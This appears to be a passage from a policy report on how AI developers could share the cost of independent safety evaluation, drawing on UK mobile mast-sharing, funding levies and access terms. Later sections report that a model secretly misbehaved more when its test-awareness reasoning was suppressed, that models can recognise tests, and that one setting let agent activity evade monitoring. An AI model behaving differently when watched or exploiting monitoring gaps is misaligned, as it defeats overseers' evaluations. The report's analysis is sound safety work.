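Pooling also takes time and money. The Frontier Model Forum's members took about a year to agree on how to share information, and the UK operators' joint purchasing ran more than two years late. In the second case, spending more than 9 on lawyers and administrators would cancel the saving.

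Grant sizes can be used to estimate roughly which case is nearer. The AI Safety Fund's second round gave $5.2 million to 11 projects, or about $470,000 each. If a shared programme needed three new test sets a year at that price, the common cost would be about $1.4 million a year.

The specific cost is mostly staff. Brundage and colleagues put METR's staff at roughly 21 to 50 people, so its 2025 budget comes to $164,000 to $390,000 per person. Apollo's assignment at OpenAI takes up to 24 months of one person's work. Three assignments of that size would keep evaluators at one company all year and, at METR's budget per person, cost between $1 million and $2.3 million.

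| Four developers | Testing separately | Pooling the common part | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case, mostly common costs | 68 | 32 | 53% |
| Invented case, mostly specific costs | 68 | 59 | 13% |
| Estimate with cheaper staff | $9.6m | $5.4m | 44% |
| Estimate with more expensive staff | $14.8m | $10.6m | 28% |

The estimate falls between the two invented cases, but it depends heavily on the number of test sets. With one new set a year instead of three, the saving drops to between 13% and 24%. The estimate also leaves out what each developer spends on hosting evaluators and answering their questions, and including that would lower the percentage saving further. Deep testing inside a company is therefore closer to the second case. Running a ready-made test set on a finished model is closer to the first, because most of the money goes into writing the questions.

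In either version of the estimate, pooling three test sets saves about $4.2 million a year, or roughly $1 million per developer. That is about 0.2% of revenue for a company that only just falls under the Illinois audit rule, and much less for the leading developers, who would need a better reason to share than the savings.

The common cost may rise, however. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a question is most useful when its difficulty is close to what the best AI systems can do. As these systems improve, only scarce and expensive experts can write questions that are hard enough. Epoch AI's *Funders* gives some idea of the sums involved. The nonprofit, which studies AI progress, received $70,000 from one donor towards its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in March 2025, and $600,000 for computing alone in July 2026. The $70,000 was not the benchmark's full cost.

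Pooling can also make a test lose its value sooner. Esposito and Zhang reduce a question's value in proportion to its exposure, meaning how far developers or their models already know what to expect. If four companies' computers receive the same questions, the questions could leak into training data from any of the four. Esposito and Zhang recommend a protected pool of continually replaced questions, with published procedures and independent management.

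### Seven terms from the UK deal

| Term in the UK deal | Does it suit shared AI testing? | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Operators own the joint company equally | Only for test sets, software and premises | Developers must not own the evaluator |
| Grants cover costs and allow no profit | Yes | Pay must not depend on the findings |
| Payments follow milestones | With changes | Pay for completed work, whatever it finds |
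| Operators pay for overruns | With changes | Members pay into a reserve in advance |
| Government recovers money from sites that become profitable | Mostly not | Return only unspent money |
| Public money pays where no firm would gain | Yes | Funding must continue as tests go out of date |
| A licence obligation backs the deal | With changes | The duty must include access to the model |

Equal ownership worked for the operators because Ofcom can drive past a mast and measure its signal, whoever built it. A shared AI evaluator would judge its own owners, and a developer can lose customers over a harsh report. If four developers owned the evaluator, all four might prefer an easier test, so equal votes would not remove the conflict of interest. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids a large developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial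 interest in the other. Under that law, a company owned by four developers could not audit any of them. It could still own test sets, software and secure rooms, as long as someone else ran the tests and wrote the reports.

Payment at cost carries over well. An evaluator that earns no profit from a contract has a little less to lose by annoying the client, though it still needs the income to pay its staff. The Illinois act lets a developer pay its auditor but forbids making the payment, or its amount, depend on the audit's results. As with the UK grants, whoever pays also needs evidence of what the work cost, because otherwise the evaluator has little reason to control its spending.

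Milestone payments need more care in AI safety testing than in rural network sharing, where an operator could show that a mast was working. Paying an evaluator when a model passes would reward leniency, and paying for each fault found would reward long lists of trivial faults. Payment should follow a finished report or a completed set of tests. The funder of a shared test set could also pay for its upkeep, for example based on the number of questions that have not leaked and that only some of the best models answer correctly.

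A mast might go over budget because the ground is difficult or the materials have to arrive by helicopter, whereas an evaluation might go over budget because the evaluator has found something alarming and needs to look further. If the company being tested had to pay the extra cost, it would have a reason to stop the work just when it was most needed, and if the evaluator had to pay, it might stop the work itself. A reserve that all the members fund in advance avoids both problems. The Illinois act takes a similar approach to the state's administrative costs. Each large developer pays its share of the expected cost for the year, plus its share of any shortfall from earlier years.

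The UK government can recover money from a subsidised mobile site that becomes commercially viable, because the area it serves may gain customers over ten years. But a test set usually loses value as models learn to pass it, so there will rarely be a profit to recover, except perhaps when a company starts selling a tool that the public paid for.

Public money is most useful for tests that no developer has much reason to buy, such as those in languages with few paying users or for dangers that would mainly affect people who are not customers. Esposito and Zhang call for lasting public investment of this kind. The UK licences barred operators from counting publicly funded coverage towards their 88% target, and a similar rule should stop developers from using public tests to replace those they would have run themselves.

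### A legal duty to be tested

Coverage obligations made it expensive for the UK operators to stay out of the deal. AI developers mostly face no comparable duty. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies handle risk, says that the companies' openness about incidents depends on their goodwill and that this is not enough. The nearest equivalents to a coverage obligation are the audits that Illinois will require and the external evaluators in the EU's code of practice.

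| | UK coverage obligation | Illinois audit | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Each mobile operator | Developers of the most advanced models with over $500m in annual revenue | Developers that sign the code |
| What they must do | Cover a set share of land by a fixed date | Hire an independent auditor every year, from 2028 | Have independent outsiders evaluate the model |
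| What the outsider checks | The signal on the ground | Whether the developer followed the act and its own safety rules | The model |
| Exceptions | Relief if costs are excessive | The developer may follow an equivalent federal rule instead | The model is "similarly safe" to one that complies, or no qualified evaluator is available |
| Cost of refusing | Fine of up to 10% of global income | Fine of up to $1m, then up to $3m for each later violation | Not signing means proving compliance with EU law in another way |

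Illinois's AI safety law requires an independent audit, unlike the otherwise similar laws in California and New York, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer obeyed the act and followed its own published safety framework, but does not have to test a model. Unlike the UK mobile operators, which could not set their own definition of coverage, the developer sets the thresholds at which it considers an ability dangerous, along with the rest of the framework. A developer with undemanding rules could therefore pass the audit easily.

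The Illinois act is stronger on access. The auditor may see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read these on the developer's premises and take no copies. None of the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI has a legal right like this, and funding would not have given them one.

For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a first fine is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue, whereas Ofcom's 10% would be $50 million for an operator of the same size. By the estimate above, the first fine could be less than the cost of a year of outside evaluation. A company might still comply to avoid bad publicity and the larger fines for repeated violations.

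The EU code is more like a coverage obligation in one respect, because outsiders evaluate the model itself. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the incentive to sign is strong. Regulators assume that a developer that follows the code complies with the AI Act, which reduces its paperwork and legal uncertainty. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues listed Meta and the Chinese developers among those that had not signed.

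The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* sets out its two exceptions in Appendix 3.5. The exception for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator could matter a great deal while so few people do this work. A shared facility with trained staff would make that exception harder to use. The exception for similar models saves money by avoiding nearly identical tests, but it relies on benchmarks to establish the similarity, and benchmarks can miss the kind of difference an evaluator would look for.

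Neither set of rules requires developers to share anything. The UK licences did not require sharing either, and EE could rely mostly on its own masts. A duty still makes sharing more attractive, because doing nothing is no longer an option. If Illinois required tests of the model as well as audits of paperwork, each developer would have to find evaluators in a small market, and it would start to make sense for developers to pay jointly to train more of them.

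In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws that create a register of evaluators and set standards for organisations that verify AI systems, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026). He also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the state should require developers to host embedded evaluators.

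### Who should pay the evaluator

An evaluator judges the companies it works with, so who funds it matters more than who funded the masts. The simplest arrangement is for each developer to pay its own evaluator, as the Illinois act allows. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors competing for such contracts may, consciously or not, start approving whatever the client does. They say this happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

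California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told CalMatters that evaluators already feel they need to be careful, "because we want them to let us back in". This pressure comes from the need for access as well as from fees. It affected METR's pilot report even though METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. Changing who pays would therefore solve only part of the problem, and a legal right of access would help with the rest.

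Funding testers through donations avoids direct payment by the companies. METR once accepted gifts from AI company employees, according to *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses gifts from these employees. Impala reports that no single source supplied half or more of METR's revenue in 2025. Large donors can still matter a great deal. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026, nearly three times METR's 2025 budget.

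Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that funding from charities does not make evaluators independent if the charities' donors also invest in AI companies. Bak-Coleman traces links among donors, companies and members of the AI Evaluator Forum, many of which grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and funds much work on AI risk. People also move between these organisations. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if BP and Shell had the same ties to the groups that evaluated them.

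Curi reports similar criticism of individuals. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from the leading developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Others in the field told Curi that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at these companies are well placed to judge the companies' models.

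Bak-Coleman also expects the replies that some donors have moved their shares into charitable funds and that some former employees have sold theirs. Bak-Coleman answers that the structure matters more than anyone's motives, and that independence depends partly on how it looks from outside. METR's own policy uses a similar test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details of a conflict would have materially less trust in the assessment.

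These links do not show that any finding was wrong, and METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Friends or investments at a company might make an evaluator too lenient, while ties to a movement worried about catastrophe might make an evaluator too alarmed. These biases do not cancel out, because a reader cannot tell which one affected a particular report. Funding from donors with different interests would help, as would a second evaluator with different backers.

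A tester funded by taxes depends on neither companies nor donors, but it relies on a government that may favour its own country's developers or, as in the US, provide little money.

Brundage and colleagues also mention insurers, which have good reason to want accurate estimates because they pay when things go wrong. This option depends on insurers agreeing to cover AI risks, which is still unsettled. Brundage and colleagues recommend no single way of paying, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

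A compulsory levy on developers looks like the most promising way to cover the common costs. The Illinois act and New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* already include a limited version, which makes large developers pay the state's costs of running the law, starting in January 2027. Neither levy funds evaluators or tests, but a legislature could extend it to do so. A levy can support a large public body. New York's financial regulator, for example, gets all its money from the firms it regulates, according to material from the New York State Assembly.

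That regulator, however, oversees more than 3,000 institutions, so it can risk displeasing any one of them. If four developers paid equally for an evaluator the size of METR, each would contribute about $2 million and could threaten to withdraw a quarter of the budget. The levy would therefore have to be compulsory. The law would also have to specify how to divide it, since both states ask for "pro rata" shares without specifying the basis. If shares were based on revenue, a developer with 5% of the group's revenue would pay about $410,000 instead of $2 million. A public body independent of the developers could then assign the evaluators, so that no company could drop one because it disliked the last report.

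## Which access terms carry over

A levy could pay for evaluators, but developers would still need to give them access. The mobile operators negotiated access terms too, though they had much less to keep secret than AI developers do. An operator that puts its antennas on a rival's mast learns the mast's location, height and equipment, and much of that is visible from the road. Ofcom publishes spectrum licences, so operators already know which frequencies their rivals use.

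An AI model can reveal much more about its owner than a mast can. A rival that copies a model's weights has the product itself, whereas a rival that inspects one of EE's masts still has to build its own. A model's internals can also show how its developer designed and trained it. Test results also rank competitors, as Ofcom's coverage figures do for mobile operators. Customers can check coverage with their own phones, but they cannot check the results for an unreleased model.

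### What a developer may fairly keep secret

Developers have different reasons for removing information from an evaluator's report, and some are better than others:

- Trade secrets, such as a training method, would help a rival build a better product.
- Security-sensitive findings, such as a gap in monitoring, would help an attacker or a misbehaving model.
- Embarrassing findings would make people trust the developer less, but would not help anyone copy or attack its models.

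A developer can justify withholding trade secrets and security-sensitive findings, but not findings that are only embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues take a similar view of embedded assessments. They cite a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that would let a developer remove material that is commercially sensitive, security-sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to another organisation, but not findings that are only unfavourable.

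"Commercially sensitive" is a loose term. A developer could try to withhold the finding that its model deceives users because the news would hurt sales. A narrower test is whether a rival could use the information to improve its own product. Under this test, the finding would not count as commercially sensitive, because a rival could mention it in an advertisement but could not use it to build anything.

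Security redactions should expire once the developer has fixed the flaw they conceal. In March, METR discovered that changing a single setting made Anthropic's software mislabel its AI agents' activity, which made the company much less likely to monitor that activity. Publishing such a flaw before it is fixed would show an agent how to escape notice. After the fix, the main harm from publishing is embarrassment, and other developers can look for the same mistake.

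Someone also has to settle disputes about what counts as sensitive. METR could not show outsiders whether the evidence Anthropic removed in November would have helped rivals. A lawyer or retired judge whom both sides accept could read the full text and rule on each disputed passage.

### Reciprocity and equal terms

Vodafone, O2 and Three each built masts for the other two to use. AI developers do not need to give one another similar access to their models if a neutral evaluator tests them all. They could instead agree that any member using the shared tests must submit its own models for testing and report any faulty questions and new jailbreaks it finds. Without such a rule, a developer could use its rivals' reports without having its own models tested.

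Equal terms would mean the same version of each test, the same tools and the same rights to correct errors and request redactions. METR's terms varied in 2026, which makes its findings harder to compare. Voluntary terms also favour the companies that stay out. Charnock and colleagues warn that hosting evaluators exposes a developer to bad publicity and legal trouble that it would avoid by refusing.

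NIST's programme for testing models on private data already has fairly equal terms. Anyone who accepts the rules may submit a model, according to NIST (2026), and the institute tests models in the order they arrive. It plans to publish each model's scores by name, with a measure of uncertainty. The queue is a weak point for safety testing, because a three-week wait matters little to a university but may be longer than a developer has set aside before a launch. A large company could also fill the queue with many versions of one model. A safety facility could prevent both problems by giving each developer a fixed number of places a year and keeping a few free for urgent cases.

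Evaluators need equal access terms as well. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its access programme. Researchers without contacts sometimes received no reply. The paper proposes that companies let trusted universities or nonprofits decide who gets an account for safety research, which would stop a company from favouring researchers it expected to report favourable findings.

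### Letting newcomers in

The UK deal guarantees newcomers wholesale access to the grant-funded sites. DCMS also expected the new coverage to benefit virtual operators, which own no network and resell capacity they buy from the main operators. Many small AI companies are in a similar position because they build products on a larger developer's model.

The rule on admitting newcomers carries over well, because adding a user to a shared test set costs almost nothing, whereas adding an operator to a mast takes space and power. But open admission is also a security risk. Someone could set up a company, join the facility and ask for its questions on biological weapons. The facility should therefore run the most dangerous tests itself and return only the results, so that it could admit newcomers without trusting them with the questions.

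### How much access is enough

The rural network has a simple minimum standard for calls and download speeds, but evaluators have no equally simple measure of whether they have seen enough. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match them to phrases that the EU code of practice uses to describe "appropriate" access.

| Level | What evaluators get | When it might be enough | Phrase in the EU code |
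|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | A minor update, or a new model with low risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | A model with significantly greater abilities | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | A step-change in abilities, or a release decision that depends on the results | "More innovative" processes |

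The code does not specify when each kind of access is necessary, so a developer could argue that black-box access is best practice and offer nothing deeper. The wording does have one advantage over the UK's speed requirement, which dates from 2018, because "best practice" should come to require more as evaluators gain better access.

Several organisations have published standards of their own:

- AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, and one of them is enough technical access to assess the feature under test. According to METR, whose staff helped to write it, the standard also covers independence and transparency.
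- STREAM, to which METR's staff also contributed, lists what companies should disclose to show that their evaluations are rigorous. By late 2025 it dealt mainly with chemical and biological weapons.
- Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its member companies use outside assessors to confirm their results or supply missing expertise. It recommends such assessments only "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to the developer.
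- NAAIMES (2026), the network of government institutes that ran the three joint testing exercises, issued a best-practice document for outside evaluators in July 2026.

AEF-1 is the best starting point for a shared facility because it covers the conditions of the work as well as the report. But good conditions do not guarantee good testing. The nearest equivalent to Ofcom's signal measurements would be to plant a fault in a model and see whether the evaluator finds it.

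### What evaluators carry between companies

The UK operators' joint company handled their sensitive network plans, and because these were documents, it could control who read them. Controlling what a person remembers is harder. Charnock and colleagues distinguish explicit knowledge, such as the details of a research strategy, from tacit knowledge, such as how engineers approach a security problem or get better work out of an agent. A contract can forbid an evaluator to pass on a document, but it can hardly prevent them from keeping the skills they gained while doing the work.

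Cooling-off periods reduce this risk. In the US, certain senior bank examiners may not accept paid work from a bank they supervised until one year after leaving their agency. AI companies would need the ban to cover their competitors too. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer's own employees may be free to move straight to a competitor. An evaluator under a strict ban might therefore be less of a risk than those employees.

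Evaluators should still apply some of what they learn at one company to others. If they find a flaw in one company's monitoring, they should look for it at the next company, but the staff there may then guess where the idea came from. To avoid revealing the source, a shared facility could add the check to a standard list that its evaluators use at every company. A small separate team whose members never visit the developers could make comparisons between companies.

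### Can testing stay apart from product development?

The UK grants paid for masts only where no operator offered coverage, so sharing did little damage to competition. The operators estimated that some 3G already reached about 4% of the target areas, so the boundary was not exact. AI developers have no equivalent geographic boundary, but they might limit sharing to safety work. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) argue that research on managing AI's risks is often in every company's interest, at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property. They expect that companies can share much of what they learn with little or no harm to their competitive position.

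That is less true of tests that measure ability. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix faults in real software. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), scores on it became a standard part of new model announcements. OpenAI also tracked progress in these abilities under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage dangerous abilities. A developer could therefore use the same score to watch for danger and to attract customers. Tests of skill in biology or cybersecurity also have both uses, because drug companies and security firms will pay for that skill.

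Developers can separate the two uses better by limiting what the facility reports back than by choosing different subjects. In a test of dangerous ability, wrong answers are reassuring, and the developer has no safety reason to know which questions its model got wrong. The facility could therefore report only whether the model crossed an agreed threshold. In a test of safeguards, however, the developer has to see each failure to fix it. Those details are less useful for making a model more capable, although better safeguards can still help to sell it.

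With only coarse results, a developer that thought its model had been marked unfairly could not check the answers itself. An independent reviewer would have to check them inside the facility.

### When a shared test leaks

Unlike a mast, which works just as well after four operators have used it, a shared test loses value once its questions leak into training data. OpenAI checked SWE-bench Verified for leaks by using one of its models to question three others, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each task. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. The tasks came from public software projects, which many companies use as training data.

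Many of the tasks were also faulty. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and they found serious problems in 59.4%. In some, the marking software required a function name that wasn't in the instructions. The roughly 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the scores and recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro.

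OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models went from solving 23.3% of the replacement benchmark's 731 public tasks to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark. Developers that had followed the recommendation would all have been relying on the same faulty measure.

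Keeping the questions secret, as NIST does, would prevent most leaks, but it would also make mistakes harder to find. OpenAI was able to audit two sets of coding tasks because it could read them. A facility with hidden questions would need its own paid reviewers. It could also publish a small sample so that outsiders could judge the quality of the questions. A model that does much better on the sample than on the hidden questions has probably been trained on the sample.

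Keeping a test secret does not stop models from outgrowing it. Most tasks in METR's original set took skilled people eight hours or less. METR then expanded the set, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the larger one as nearly saturated. Longer tasks are more expensive to prepare because METR has to time people doing them. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities involved in AI research are getting harder to measure.

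Checking questions also takes a lot of skilled work. Three experts reviewed each of the 1,699 candidate tasks for SWE-bench Verified. That is almost 5,100 reviews, or about ten for each task in the final set, and many of those tasks were still faulty. The later audits added more than 800 reviews for that set and about 1,400 for its replacement.

AI can do part of this work. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, a process that relied heavily on AI agents found 200 broken tasks, and human reviewers found 249. Writing good new tests is harder for models than finding broken ones. METR asked models to design evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For now, a shared facility would have to keep paying people to write new tests.

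### When a model recognises a test

Even a secret question can be useless if the model detects that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Their main measure is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored highest in their family.

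A model that can recognise a test may not behave differently in one, but other experiments suggest that some do. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model secretly misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, including whether it was in a test. It misbehaved less often when they introduced reasoning about being in a test. A model that recognises a test may therefore look safer than it is.

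A shared facility could make it easier for models to recognise tests. If every developer used the same software, imitation websites and style of instructions, models could learn to recognise every developer's tests at once. The facility should vary these details and draw some of its tasks from real use.

A shared facility should also avoid treating every model the same way. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen because they revealed one model's awareness of tests could work little better than chance on another. They instead used a common pool of 20 questions and chose the best few for each model. This approach suits a shared facility, which could own the pool and adjust each test to the model.

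Some of the material for this work has to come from developers. Li and colleagues found that about 11% of the variation in their scores for real conversations depended on which model had produced the conversation, so they recommend comparing a model's tests with real conversations from the same family of models. Developers hold most of those conversations, and many are private.

### Shared blind spots

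Suppose four developers' models have the same dangerous fault, and any one team of testers has a 20% chance of missing it. If one team tests all four models with the same method, there is a 20% chance that all four pass. If four teams test one model each and make unrelated mistakes, the chance that they all miss the fault is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. A team that finds the fault can warn the others.

Separate teams often make related mistakes. They may use the same public test set, hire people with the same training or rely on the same AI model to mark the answers. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's tests, so a shared AI marker could introduce the same errors into every team's results. Four separate organisations may therefore offer less protection than the calculation suggests.

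When evaluators at a shared facility find a fault in one model, they can look for it in the others, which separate teams cannot do. To keep this advantage while reducing the risk of a shared blind spot, developers could share a basic set of tests, have at least two groups write them, and pay a different evaluator to examine each model without first seeing the shared results. The extra evaluator would use up some of the savings from pooling, but would be most useful for dangers that could spread far beyond a developer's customers.

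### What developers can pool

The parts of an evaluation differ greatly in how much they reveal.

| Part of an evaluation | How to share it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing software, contract templates and report formats | Openly | They reveal almost nothing about any model |
| Human scores, sample questions and retired tests | Openly, unless they would help an attacker | Others can reuse them and check their quality |
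| Current questions | Through a neutral body | Developers could train on them |
| Dangerous questions | Through a neutral body, permanently | An attacker could learn from them |
| Trained evaluators | Through a neutral body, with waiting periods | They are scarce but may carry secrets |
| Warnings about faults | Through a neutral body at first, then openly | Publication is safer after a fix |
| Black-box tests of a finished model | Through a neutral body | The weights can stay with the developer |
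| Weights, training data and versions saved during training | Only inside the developer | They reveal how to build the model |
| Monitoring systems and interviews with staff | Only inside the developer | Evaluators need to see the live system and how people use it |

A developer can keep material in-house and still let embedded evaluators examine it, and they may not need to see all of it. Charnock and colleagues, drawing on Apollo Research, note that the tasks used to train a model are sensitive mainly in bulk. An evaluator could check a random sample for tasks that reward cheating without learning the whole training method. Some white-box work also belongs in-house. For example, researchers have changed the internal signals linked to a model's awareness of being tested and seen its behaviour change, which they could not have done with prompts alone.

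The facility can publish its secret test questions once the test becomes too easy for the best models, provided the questions are harmless. Other researchers can then check them for mistakes.

### What small and open-weight developers need

A small developer may have nobody to negotiate an evaluation contract and no secure office to host an evaluator. It would gain most from a standard contract, a low fee and staff who can run the tests for it. It also has good reason to fear that larger members will learn about its work, so they should not be able to see its bookings or results before publication.

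Open-weight developers publish their weights, so they have less to hide, but they also have more reason to test early. Bengio and colleagues warn that the risks of a published model spread across borders and that nobody can reverse the release, whereas a company that keeps its weights can repair a safeguard afterwards. Evaluators therefore need more than black-box access. They need the model itself before release and enough computing power to retrain it for harmful purposes, as an attacker might.

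A developer that intends to publish its weights can hand them over to a shared testing facility more easily than a closed developer can, because the facility would have to protect them only until the release. The facility could also run every test on its own computers, so the developer would never see the test questions.

Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. A secret test that has become too easy for the best closed models could therefore still be hard enough for open-weight models, and the facility could use it on them for several more months before writing a replacement.
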